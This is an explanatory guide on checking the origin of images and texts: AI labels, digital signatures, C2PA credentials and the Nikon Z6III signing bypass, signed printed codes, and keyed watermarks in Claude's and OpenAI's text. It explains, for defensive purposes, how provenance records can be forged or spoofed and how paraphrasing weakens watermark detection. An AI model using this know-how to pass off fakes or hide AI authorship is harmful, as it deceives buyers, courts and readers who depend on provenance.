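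Even without a denial, suspicion can hurt an honest publisher. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Readers who believed a picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less favourable towards the news outlet, in both their interest in its newsletter and their view of its quality, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels did little to correct such mistakes.

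### How labels change what readers believe

An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true. Readers tend to confuse the two. A newspaper can illustrate an accurate report with an AI image, and a scammer can put a false caption under a real photograph.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the EU and the United States and asked them to judge whether each post's claim was true. Each post paired a real or AI-made image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on all the AI images. In the last group, a third of the labels were wrong or missing.

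The labels raised the share of false claims illustrated by AI images that participants correctly rejected from 82.1 percent to 84.9 percent. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI images, and more likely to believe false claims next to real photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

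To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The score for telling true claims from false ones is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person believed, FA is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, and someone who believes 60 percent of the true claims and 40 percent of the false ones scores about 0.51. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This drop is small and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges, and there is no sign that they made people better.

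The third group also saw false AI labels on some real photographs. Its accuracy on real photographs did not differ measurably from that of the group with correct labels. But each person saw only four real photographs with false labels, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

To look more closely at pictures without labels, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The "Misleading" label had about the same effect, which suggests that people react to a label as a general warning and pay little attention to its wording.

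Pictures without a label gained 0.019 points (0.057 standard deviations) among people who had seen labels on other pictures, about a fifth of the direct effect. This gain may still matter, because most feeds contain far more posts without labels than with them.

The harm depends on which unlabelled pictures gain trust. For real photographs the gain was 0.024, which is welcome if people had been too suspicious of them. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, that also found people trusted unlabelled content more when only some items had labels. In those experiments too, labels made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

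Labels have less influence on opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were given no author. The messages shifted views by 9.74 points on average, and the stated author made no significant difference. Most participants believed the labels, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, so they hadn't overlooked them. A British survey experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), likewise found that a label made a news article seem less accurate without changing support for the policy it discussed. This may be reasonable, because a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas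 a photograph of a warehouse is worthless as evidence if an AI generated it.

Other studies found that labels had weaker effects, or the opposite of those intended. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and notes from other users on 1,018 people in the Netherlands and concluded that labelling had limited impact overall. Notes from other users worked best on false images about immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. The Debrief describes an experiment with over 400 participants in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and correct ones less credible. Perhaps some readers associate AI with scientific expertise.

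### When to believe a label

Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* warns companies that they may get fewer reactions if they disclose AI use. A company that wants its customers' trust may accept this, but a swindler will leave the label off or remove it. Visible labels therefore mostly identify AI content from people who don't mind others knowing.

Farid and Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, both told 404 Media that easy removal is no reason to stop marking videos. A visible label takes little effort to add, needs no special software to read and prevents many innocent misunderstandings, but it can't protect anyone against a person who intends to deceive.

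A reader should therefore ask who would gain from the label. If a supplier's sales manager sends a warehouse video with a Veo logo, the buyer can treat the logo as an accidental admission that the video is AI-generated. The manager wants the buyer to believe the warehouse is real and has no reason to put a Veo logo on a real recording. The buyer should ask for an explanation and, if the order is worth it, have someone visit the warehouse.

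If a competitor of X forwards the same video to show that X fakes its stock, the logo is much weaker evidence, because the competitor had a motive to add it. The buyer should get the original file from X and compare the two. If the manager's video has no logo, the buyer knows no more about the brackets than before the video arrived.

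## Verifying a digital signature, in metadata or in a printed code

After the questions about its warehouse video, X offers to resend the bracket contract with a digital signature. When the buyer opens the new PDF, the PDF reader displays a message that the signature is valid and belongs to X. To produce that message, the software did some arithmetic and checked a list of organisations trusted to identify signers.

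### How the signature binds X to the wording

Verifying a digital signature starts with a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from the whole file. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one.

1. X's software computes the hash of the contract.
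2. It combines the hash with X's private key to make the signature, then attaches the signature and X's certificate to the PDF.
3. The buyer's software computes the hash of the file it received and uses X's public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.
4. It checks the certificate, which is a statement by a certificate authority that this public key belongs to X.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. Let the hash be the quantity plus the price, divided by 33, keeping only the remainder. For 10,000 brackets at 4 euros,

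h = (10,000 + 4) mod 33 = 5

X's private key is 7, and its public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. X signs by raising the hash to the power of 7 and again keeping only the remainder:

s = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

The buyer's software raises the signature to the power of 3 and gets the hash back:

14³ mod 33 = 5

Suppose someone changes the price from 4 euros to 3. The altered contract's hash is 10,003 mod 33 = 4, but the signature still gives 5, so step 3 fails. Step 4 still succeeds because the certificate hasn't changed.

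To sign the new hash, the forger needs the private key. In the toy version, this is easy to find. 33 is 3 × 11, and anyone who knows those factors can calculate the private exponent, 7, because 7 times the public exponent, 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). A typical real key contains a 617-digit number that no publicly known method can factor on existing computers. A large enough quantum computer could, so standards bodies are introducing new signature methods.

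The toy hash is also too weak. An offer of 10,001 brackets at 3 euros has the same hash as the original, so a forger could move X's genuine signature to it. With SHA-256, finding a second contract with the same hash as one X has already signed would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A forger who drafts both contracts and persuades X to sign one would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far too many to carry out.

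A forger can also change the price and sign the result with their own key. Step 3 then succeeds, but the forger has no certificate in X's name, so step 4 fails.

| What someone does to the signed contract | Does the signature fit the text? | Does a valid certificate name X? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 4 euros to 3 | No | Yes |
| Changes the price and signs with their own key | Yes | No |
| Changes the price and signs with X's stolen key | Yes | Yes, until the authority revokes it |
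| Sends the unaltered contract to someone else | Yes | Yes |

The buyer therefore has to read the name the software displays instead of just looking for a green tick, because a company called X Trading can get a valid certificate in its own name. PDFs also allow additions after signing, such as comments, so the buyer should check that the PDF software reports no later changes.

The certificate is itself signed and has an expiry date. The buyer's software comes with the public keys of the authorities it trusts and uses them to check the authorities' signatures the same way it checks X's. If a thief gets X's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if the buyer's software checks for revocations. Many signatures also include a time stamp from a separate service, as evidence that X signed while its certificate was valid.

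This buyer already has a reliable telephone number for X, so they can also call and ask someone there to read out the hash of the company's public key. The buyer can then compare it with the hash of the key in the PDF, without relying on a certificate authority.

### Stealing a key or deceiving someone who has one

Breaking the mathematics is infeasible, so a forger will look for a way to get or use a valid key. Nikon's first system for signing photographs failed this way in 2011. According to a description relayed in Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, the camera hashed the picture and its metadata separately and signed both hashes with RSA, but Nikon had not protected the private key properly. Photography Bay (2011) reported that ElcomSoft, a security company, extracted the key and made fake photographs that Nikon's own checking software accepted.

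A camera needs a private key to sign pictures, so a manufacturer that sells signing cameras gives every customer, including dishonest ones, a device containing a key. X can protect its key better by keeping it on a device that makes signatures but never releases the key, and locking that device away. A thief would then have to steal the device and its PIN, or break into X's network while the device was connected.

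Certificate authorities can also fail. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created more than 500 false certificates, including some for Google's websites. Software that trusted DigiNotar accepted them until its makers removed the company from their lists of trusted authorities. A swindler might also use forged company papers to get an authority to issue a certificate in X's name.

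The easiest way to misuse a digital signature is probably to deceive the person who signs. If the buyer secretly changes the price before returning the contract for signature, and X's manager signs without rereading it, the altered contract carries a genuine signature. An employee with access to the key can also sign without authority, just as they could misuse a genuine ink seal.

### What a Content Credential contains

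Content Credentials use the same four steps for photographs, videos and some documents. C2PA calls the signed record a manifest and the statements in it assertions.

If X photographs its warehouse with a signing camera, one assertion might record that a camera took the picture, and another would contain a hash of the image data. The camera also hashes the assertions, lists those hashes in a claim and signs the claim. If someone later changes the picture or an assertion, it will no longer match its recorded hash. If X crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest and keeps the first, so a viewer can follow the photograph's history.

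The signature normally comes from the camera or the software, not from the person using it. Under C2PA's current rules, a product must be evaluated before it can get a signing certificate. A Content Credential that Adobe's software attached to the bracket contract would therefore identify that software, but it would not show that X issued the contract. To show that, X has to sign the PDF with its own key.

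C2PA publishes a trust list of certificate authorities and another of time-stamping services. Any authority that meets the organisation's certificate policy can join the first list, according to a white paper by C2PA (2025). An older interim list has accepted no new certificates since January 1, 2026, but checking tools can still refer to it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists* page. Because this is optional, two tools that work properly may disagree about a photograph with a certificate from the old list.

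According to Anthropic, the credential on an image from Claude, like Claude's text watermark, shows only that Claude may have been involved and doesn't identify the user. If X's sales manager asked Claude to convert a real photograph of the warehouse to another format, the new file could carry the same credential as an image of a warehouse that Claude had invented.

Anthropic also says its free checker reads only the attached credential, not the file itself. Taken literally, this means the checker does not recompute the image's hash and would miss a credential copied from another file. A buyer who needs to know whether a picture has changed should also use a general C2PA checker.

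### How the record gets lost

A manifest is stored in the file alongside the picture, so software can drop it without changing any pixels. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the manifest. If X's manager sends the warehouse photograph through a chat app, the buyer may receive a smaller copy with no manifest.

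Even if a manifest survives, it may no longer match the image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that recompressing an image invalidates its hash even though the image looks the same. A failed check therefore doesn't prove tampering, but it is a reason to ask for the original file.

C2PA also allows looser links between a picture and its record, such as a watermark or a perceptual hash, which is a hash that stays nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends combining the two kinds of mark. A watermark holds little information, but it can survive long enough to lead a checker to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Because a perceptual hash tolerates small changes, an attacker can construct a different picture that matches it and leads the checker to someone else's record.

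The EU's code of practice asks AI companies for signed, time-stamped metadata, and IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says only C2PA fits that description. But viewers may not receive this metadata, because even platforms that check uploads for Content Credentials may not pass the record on. A viewer who sees only a short label has to trust the platform's reading of the record.

A record can be lost in so many ways that its absence is almost no evidence about the picture. But if X's manager claims that a signed photograph exists, the buyer should ask for the original file as an email attachment and be wary if it never arrives.

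### The Nikon camera that signed an AI image

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III camera its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service installed a certificate on the camera so the camera could sign photographs to the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust.

About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. The camera can make a multiple exposure by blending a picture already on the memory card into a new one. In Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack reported that the camera accepted a stored picture from a different camera and signed the result as its own. He noted that this bypassed the cryptography without breaking it.

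Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Horshack then wrote software to put any digital image into Nikon's file format, and his camera signed a picture of a pug flying an airliner, which he had made with Google's Gemini. The colours were wrong, he said, only because he hadn't had time to write a proper colour conversion.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email Nikon sent to registered users later that month. The company said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on users' pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, presumably because Nikon had no reliable way to tell their pictures from fakes.

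The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but didn't disable those already on cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that owners could keep signing pictures as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service. Revoking the certificates should have made these pictures fail verification, but the available tools didn't check for revocation by default. Horshack's fake did fail when he made a tool run that check.

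Some tools still handled the revocation incorrectly months later. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. In the paper's later test, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on an AI image from the camera as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation.

Nikon's service was still disabled on August 25, 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The Z6III received another firmware update in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes to lens support and fixes for exposure faults but does not mention signing.

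Horshack needed two cameras and some programming skill, far less than forging a signature mathematically would take. After he published the method, another owner of a signing camera would have needed even less skill. A buyer of a signed photograph should therefore ask whether the camera model has a known flaw and use a checker that looks for revoked certificates.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. As of December 2026 it works only for still images, so X could not have used it for the warehouse video. It also can't establish whose warehouse is in the picture, so X could photograph a neighbour's.

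### Wrong dates, wrong places and expired records

The Nikon flaw was in one camera, but Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in the C2PA standard itself. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

An attacker can replace the time stamp on a signed file without breaking the signature, because the time stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp. The researchers changed the date on a signed image, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. A dishonest seller could try this to make an old photograph of a full warehouse appear to date from this week.

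The location recorded in a signed file can also be false. The standard lets a device leave parts of a file unprotected, partly so that people can delete private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location unprotected. The researchers inserted a false location into a picture from the phone, and a checking tool displayed it without detecting the change.

A signed file can also stop passing verification as it ages. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that content signed with a certificate on the interim list, while that certificate was valid, will always count as valid under the old trust rules. The Arizona case suggests that users can't rely on their tools to apply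 that rule.

C2PA's supporters cite its conformance programme, which certifies cameras, software and checking tools. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* says the programme confirms that a product correctly creates, signs and reads manifests. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, without an examination of how the product works. The two tools that disagreed about the Nikon image were both certified, which supports this criticism.

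None of the examples in the researchers' summary alters the visible picture while leaving an uncompromised camera's signature intact. A buyer can still give a valid credential considerable weight as evidence that the picture hasn't changed since signing, but much less as evidence of when or where someone took it. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, fixed none of the remaining problems.

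### Signed codes on paper

Some researchers embed a signature in the wording of a text instead of in metadata, and several governments print one on paper in a two-dimensional code, a square pattern of dots that a phone can scan. France's 2D-Doc standard puts such codes on tax notices and utility bills, which people use to prove their income or address. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has a guideline for similar codes, called digital seals, and German authorities print them on the arrival certificates they issue to asylum seekers.

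X could print a code like this on the bracket contract. Its software would select the most important details, such as the names of the two companies, the quantity, the price and the date, sign them with X's private key, and put the details and the signature in the code. The buyer's app would scan the code, check the signature with X's public key and display the signed details. The buyer would then compare them with the printed contract.

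If a forger changes 4 euros to 3 on the paper, the code still passes the app's check because the code hasn't changed. But the app displays 4 euros, so a buyer who compares it with the paper will see the difference. The same comparison exposes a code copied from another contract. A hurried buyer who reads only "valid signature" will miss both kinds of forgery.

The code protects only the details inside it. If X left the delivery terms out of the code, a forger could rewrite them on page two and checking the code would not reveal the change. The largest Data Matrix code, the type that 2D-Doc uses, holds 2,335 letters and digits, which is too few for most contracts. X could include a hash of the full text instead, but then the buyer's software would have to read every printed character correctly, since one misread comma would change the hash.

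Printing, scanning and taking screenshots destroy metadata, but a printed code still works after all three if its dots remain legible. A photocopy of the whole contract therefore passes every check, since its code is genuine and matches its text. Security engineers call this kind of reuse a replay.

Whether a replay does any harm depends on the document. A copied tax notice still gives the right income for the person it names, so a landlord only needs to check that the applicant is that person. Two copies of a voucher for 100 brackets are more dangerous, because X might hand over 200. X can prevent this by giving each voucher a serial number and recording each redemption, but the person at the warehouse then has to check X's records as well as the signature.

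Another defence is to tie the document to something harder to copy. Under the international standard for signed codes on visas, the code includes the traveller's passport number, so a photocopied visa is useless in a different passport. The code alone cannot show whether the person at the border is the passport's owner.

Digital files can be replayed too. A fraudster who obtains X's signed contract could email it to the buyer and ask for the deposit to go to a new bank account. The signature would verify, because nobody changed the contract. If X includes the buyer's name, a contract number and its own bank details in the signed text, the buyer can see that the account in the email is wrong.

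### Electronic company seals

An electronic seal is a digital signature in the name of a company instead of a person. It may appear on the page as a red circle, like an ink stamp, but anyone can paste the same picture into an unsigned PDF. The buyer therefore has to open the PDF reader's signature panel to check whether the file is signed. If X prints the sealed contract and scans it, the scan will show the circle but won't contain the signature.

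The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and signatures, defines several grades of seal. An advanced seal must identify the company that made it, be under that company's control and reveal any later change to the document. A qualified seal must also be made with an approved device and use a certificate from a provider that has passed an official assessment.

Under Article 35 of the regulation, a court must presume that a document with a qualified seal comes from the company named in the certificate and has not changed. Suppose X had a German subsidiary that sealed the offer at 4 euros and later denied it. The court would presume the offer was genuine, and the subsidiary would have to produce evidence against it, for instance that someone had stolen the signing device. With a lower-grade seal, the buyer could still submit the document as evidence but would have to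 persuade the court of its origin.

The presumption covers neither the truth of the contents nor the authority of the employee who used the seal. The regulation also treats a person's qualified signature as equal to a handwritten one but has no such rule for a company's seal. For a large contract, it is safer to get a director's qualified signature as well.

X is in China, and a seal from a Chinese provider gets the EU presumption only if the EU has recognised that provider's service as equivalent. In China, national rules of 2025 gave electronic seals the same standing as physical ones. CMS's *Electronic signature law in commercial contracts in China*, written before that change, mentions rules only in certain cities, such as Shanghai and Beijing, and advises against electronic seals in case of doubt.

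CMS also notes that China's internet courts, which hear certain disputes over online dealings, must accept electronic data as authentic if signatures, reliable time stamps or hash checks prove that it is. It doubts that a pasted picture of a handwritten signature has legal effect, because the picture is easy to manipulate. The buyer should therefore keep X's original signed PDF, not just a printout, in case of a dispute.

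Even a valid seal won't help the buyer recover a deposit that X has already spent, so the buyer would still be wise to insist on a bank guarantee or pay on delivery.

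## Testing a text for a keyed watermark

The signature on the new PDF is valid, so the buyer knows that X issued the offer. X's sales manager now sends a two-page inspection report in English, by an engineer who supposedly visited the warehouse and counted the crates. The buyer suspects that Claude wrote the report and that nobody counted anything. A digital signature would not settle this, because X can sign a text that someone else wrote. If Claude wrote the report, the evidence is in the wording, and only a detector with Anthropic's secret key can find it.

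### How a key replaces the random draw

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, a model continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" in 9,997 of 10,000 draws. After "The weather today is cold and", the words "gray" and "overcast" are about equally likely, so the choice between them is random.

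Claude's watermark changes only the source of the randomness. The software replaces the ordinary random number with one computed from the secret key and the preceding words (four, according to Raschka).

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French AI company Mistral's account of its own watermark, compares testing for a keyed watermark to checking a series of coin tosses. Suppose a program computes a series of heads and tails from a secret number. The series looks like real tosses, but anyone who knows the number can reproduce it. The probability that twelve tosses of an ordinary coin would match it is 2⁻¹², about 1 in 4,000.

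Words are harder to handle than coin flips because their probabilities change from one position to the next. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a rule that deals with this.

### Aaronson's rule and its score

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, set out the rule. For each candidate token, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. If p is the probability that the model gives the candidate, then

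next token = the candidate with the largest r^(1/p)

Suppose Claude is writing the engineer's report and has reached "I ___ the crates".

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| checked | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| examined | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

Claude writes "checked". The word "examined" had a larger r than "counted" but came last, because the model gave it a low probability and the rule therefore raised its r to the tenth power.

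The rule preserves the model's probabilities. The candidate with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. For a random r, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random, p times an hour on average. If each candidate is a bus line, the first bus to arrive is "checked" with probability 0.3, its share of all the buses. Over many different contexts, Claude would therefore write "checked" as often as it would without a watermark.

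The detector doesn't need the model, the prompt or the probabilities. It takes each token that appears in the text, computes r for that token again and adds up

S = Σ −ln(1 − r)

A person writing without the key chooses words independently of r, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each term of the sum averages 1. For n tokens of unmarked text, S follows a Gamma(n, 1) distribution, which has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √n. In marked text, the generator selects tokens with a high r more often, so the terms tend to be larger. "Checked" contributes −ln(0.2), or 1.61.

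How much a token adds depends on how much choice the model had. If only one word was possible, it was chosen regardless of its r, so its term still averages 1. If k words were equally likely, the one with the largest r was chosen, and the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which gives 1.5 for two words, 2.08 for four and 2.93 for ten.

### How much text the test needs

Take a passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, in which half the tokens leave no choice and the other half offer two equally likely words. If the passage carries Aaronson's watermark, its expected score is

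100 × 1 + 100 × 1.5 = 250

Unmarked text of 200 tokens averages a score of 200, with a standard deviation of 14, and reaches 250 by chance about once in 2,000 times. At 800 tokens with the same mix, marked text should average 1,000, while unmarked text averages 800 and reaches 1,000 by chance only about 2.6 times in 100 billion. The probability falls this much because four times as much text raises the expected excess from 50 points to 200 but only doubles the standard deviation.

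The same arithmetic gives poor results for predictable or lightly edited text.

| Marked text | Expected score | Unmarked average | How often unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens, half with two options | 1,000 | 800 | 2.6 in 100 billion |
| 200 tokens, half with two options | 250 | 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 tokens, a tenth with two options | 210 | 200 | 24 percent |
| 200 tokens by a person, in which the model chose ten corrections | 205 | 200 | 35 percent |

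The third row could be a clause of the bracket contract, with its fixed legal phrases, names and figures. The fourth row makes the watermark look stronger than it would be, because it assumes that every correction had an equally good alternative, when most spelling mistakes have only one right correction. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which leaves no choice of what comes next for the watermark to influence. Code usually has to be exact too, so Claude marks it more sparsely, mainly where wording is free, as in comments.

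These are expected scores, and real ones vary. About half of marked passages like the one in the second row score below 250. A company therefore has to choose a threshold, and a stricter one misses more marked text. At 200 tokens, a threshold of about 234 limits false positives to 1 percent and detects 85 percent of these marked passages. Limiting false positives to 0.1 percent requires a threshold of about 247, which detects only 58 percent.

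OpenAI got similar results with its own text watermark, textGrain, which uses a different method. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of 1 percent false positives, the detector found about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

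No method can mark a word that the writer had to use, but better methods can make a watermark somewhat easier to detect in predictable text. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TTMark* that existing methods of this kind treat each token separately, so their strength depends on how uncertain each single choice is. Their method marks pairs of neighbouring tokens instead, and they report better detection across several models without a loss of quality.

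### The tournament behind Claude's watermark

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It belongs to the same family as Aaronson's scheme but picks words through a knockout tournament.

The software first draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can be drawn more than once. Suppose the four candidates for the gap in the engineer's report are "counted", "checked", "counted" and "examined". For each round, the key gives every word a 0 or a 1. In each match, a word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and a random choice settles ties.

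1. In round one, "checked" has a 1 and the other words have a 0. "Checked" beats the first "counted". The second "counted" ties with "examined" and wins the draw.
2. In round two, the key gives out new numbers. "Checked" has a 1 again and "counted" has a 0, so Claude writes "checked".

The detector looks up the numbers for "checked" and finds two 1s in two rounds, where an unmarked word would average one. It then adds up the 1s over all rounds and tokens and calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a total at least as high.

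When two words are equally likely, the winner of a single round has a 62.5 percent chance of carrying a 1, compared with 50 percent for a word in unmarked text. Half the time, both entrants are the same word, and the chance is 50 percent. Otherwise they differ, and the winner carries a 1 unless both words carry a 0, so the chance is 75 percent. If only one word is possible, every entrant is that word and the chance stays at 50 percent, so predictable text is as much of a problem here as in Aaronson's scheme.

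Later rounds strengthen the watermark less because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of candidates. Milis and colleagues used 30 rounds when they tested SynthID-Text. In principle, 30 rounds require more than a billion candidates, but software can calculate how each round changes the probabilities without drawing every candidate.

### Which companies mark their text

Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude in August 2026, starting with models launched on or after August 2. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives December 2 as the EU's deadline for older models. By early December, Anthropic's list of supported models included Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2, Opus 3 and 4.5 to 5.5, Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5, and Haiku 4.5 and 5.5. The watermark applies worldwide, and for most of these models it also applies through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's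 cloud services.

Six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. A low temperature, for example, can make the model pick the most probable word nearly every time, so the key has little effect on the text.

Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to declaude's *How AI text watermarking works*. OpenAI still listed only images and audio in late summer, but on October 5 it announced that it would add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Customers anywhere can also turn the watermark on for certain models in OpenAI's API, where it is off by default. Milis and colleagues also count TextSeal, a variant of Aaronson's scheme from researchers at Meta, among the methods in production. Mistral published its own variant on December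 2.

OpenAI had hesitated for years to watermark ChatGPT's text. Willison (2024) relays a survey in which 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The EU's rules reduce the risk of losing users to an unmarked rival, since rivals that serve the European market have to mark their text too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

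The buyer of the brackets can't test the inspection report. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people have no access to Claude's detector, which was still in private preview in early December. OpenAI accepts applications for access from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case.

The buyer could paste the report into an AI detection program such as Pangram, but such programs don't have Anthropic's key, so they look for habits of style common in AI writing instead of the watermark. An engineer who happens to write that way could fail the test without having used AI.

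### What a positive result means

Suppose a university with access tests the report for the buyer and the score is far above the threshold. Unless someone forged the mark, Claude probably wrote, translated or heavily edited the text. The engineer may still have counted every crate, written the report in Chinese and asked Claude for an English version. The buyer should ask for the Chinese original and call the engineer.

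Axios warned press officers that using Claude just to clean up a release could leave an AI signature on it. Whether it does depends largely on the length of the text and the number of changes. Under Aaronson's scheme, with two equally likely words at each choice, the model would have to choose about 69 of 200 tokens for the expected score to reach a 1 percent threshold. In an 800-token report, it would have to choose about 135, or 17 percent of the text. Fewer would be enough if each choice had more than two options. A long report can therefore test positive after fairly moderate editing, while a positive result for a single paragraph suggests that the model chose much of the wording.

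The result also applies only to the text as a whole, so it doesn't show which sentences came from Claude. The engineer may have written the sentence with the number of crates. The university could test each paragraph separately, but short paragraphs give weak results, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why a negative result means little

If Anthropic's detector finds nothing, the engineer may still have used ChatGPT, because the detector cannot find OpenAI's watermark. Willison pointed out that someone determined to cheat can choose a model that leaves no mark. A report Claude wrote in spring 2026 has no watermark either, even if the same model marks its text today.

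Mixing unmarked text into marked text makes the watermark harder to detect. By itself, the 200-token passage with an expected score of 250 has an 85 percent chance of exceeding a 1 percent threshold. If the engineer uses it in an 800-token report and writes the other 600 tokens without AI, the chance that the whole report exceeds its own 1 percent threshold falls to about 27 percent.

Changing one token also disrupts the watermark in the next few, because the detector computes each token's r from that token and the ones before it. If r depends on the four preceding tokens and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, a token keeps its original r only if it and the four before it are all unchanged. The probability of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. The expected score of the 200-token passage then drops from 250 to 212, and about one in five unmarked texts scores at least that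 high.

OpenAI's tests showed a similar drop. After 25 percent of the words were changed, its detector found the watermark in only 17 percent of passages.

Milis and colleagues measured how paraphrasing affects watermark detection. They generated 1,000 answers, averaging 360 tokens, to open-ended questions and set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. They tested Aaronson's scheme and an older one, which uses the key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step and then makes green words more likely. They tested each scheme with one key and with two, picking one of the two at random for each token.

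| Watermark | Texts missed after plain paraphrasing | Texts missed after random changes to 10% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme, one key | 70.4% | 1.5% |
| Aaronson's scheme, two keys | 82.0% | 6.7% |
| Green and red lists, one key | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Green and red lists, two keys | 95.2% | 34.4% |

The paraphraser in these tests had no access to the detector and no special knowledge of the watermark. The tests didn't cover Claude's version of SynthID-Text, which may do better or worse. Still, if most paraphrased texts pass as unmarked, a negative result is almost no evidence that a writer who wanted to hide the use of AI didn't use it. A negative result counts for more if the writer had no reason to hide anything, the text is long, and there is good reason to think any AI involved would have been a supported Claude model.

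The last column is more encouraging, since the detector missed only 1.5 percent of those texts after the random changes, including any it would have missed without them. So an engineer who changes a few phrases in a long report probably won't remove the watermark, at least with a scheme like Aaronson's.

### Whether the watermark harms the writing

The writer John Gruber objected to Claude's watermark as soon as Anthropic explained it. His main argument, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), is that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "Leaping at a chance" is slightly different from "jumping at an opportunity", and he wants a model to choose the best word every time. He accepts compromises over speed and cost because they benefit the user, but in his view the watermark serves other people.

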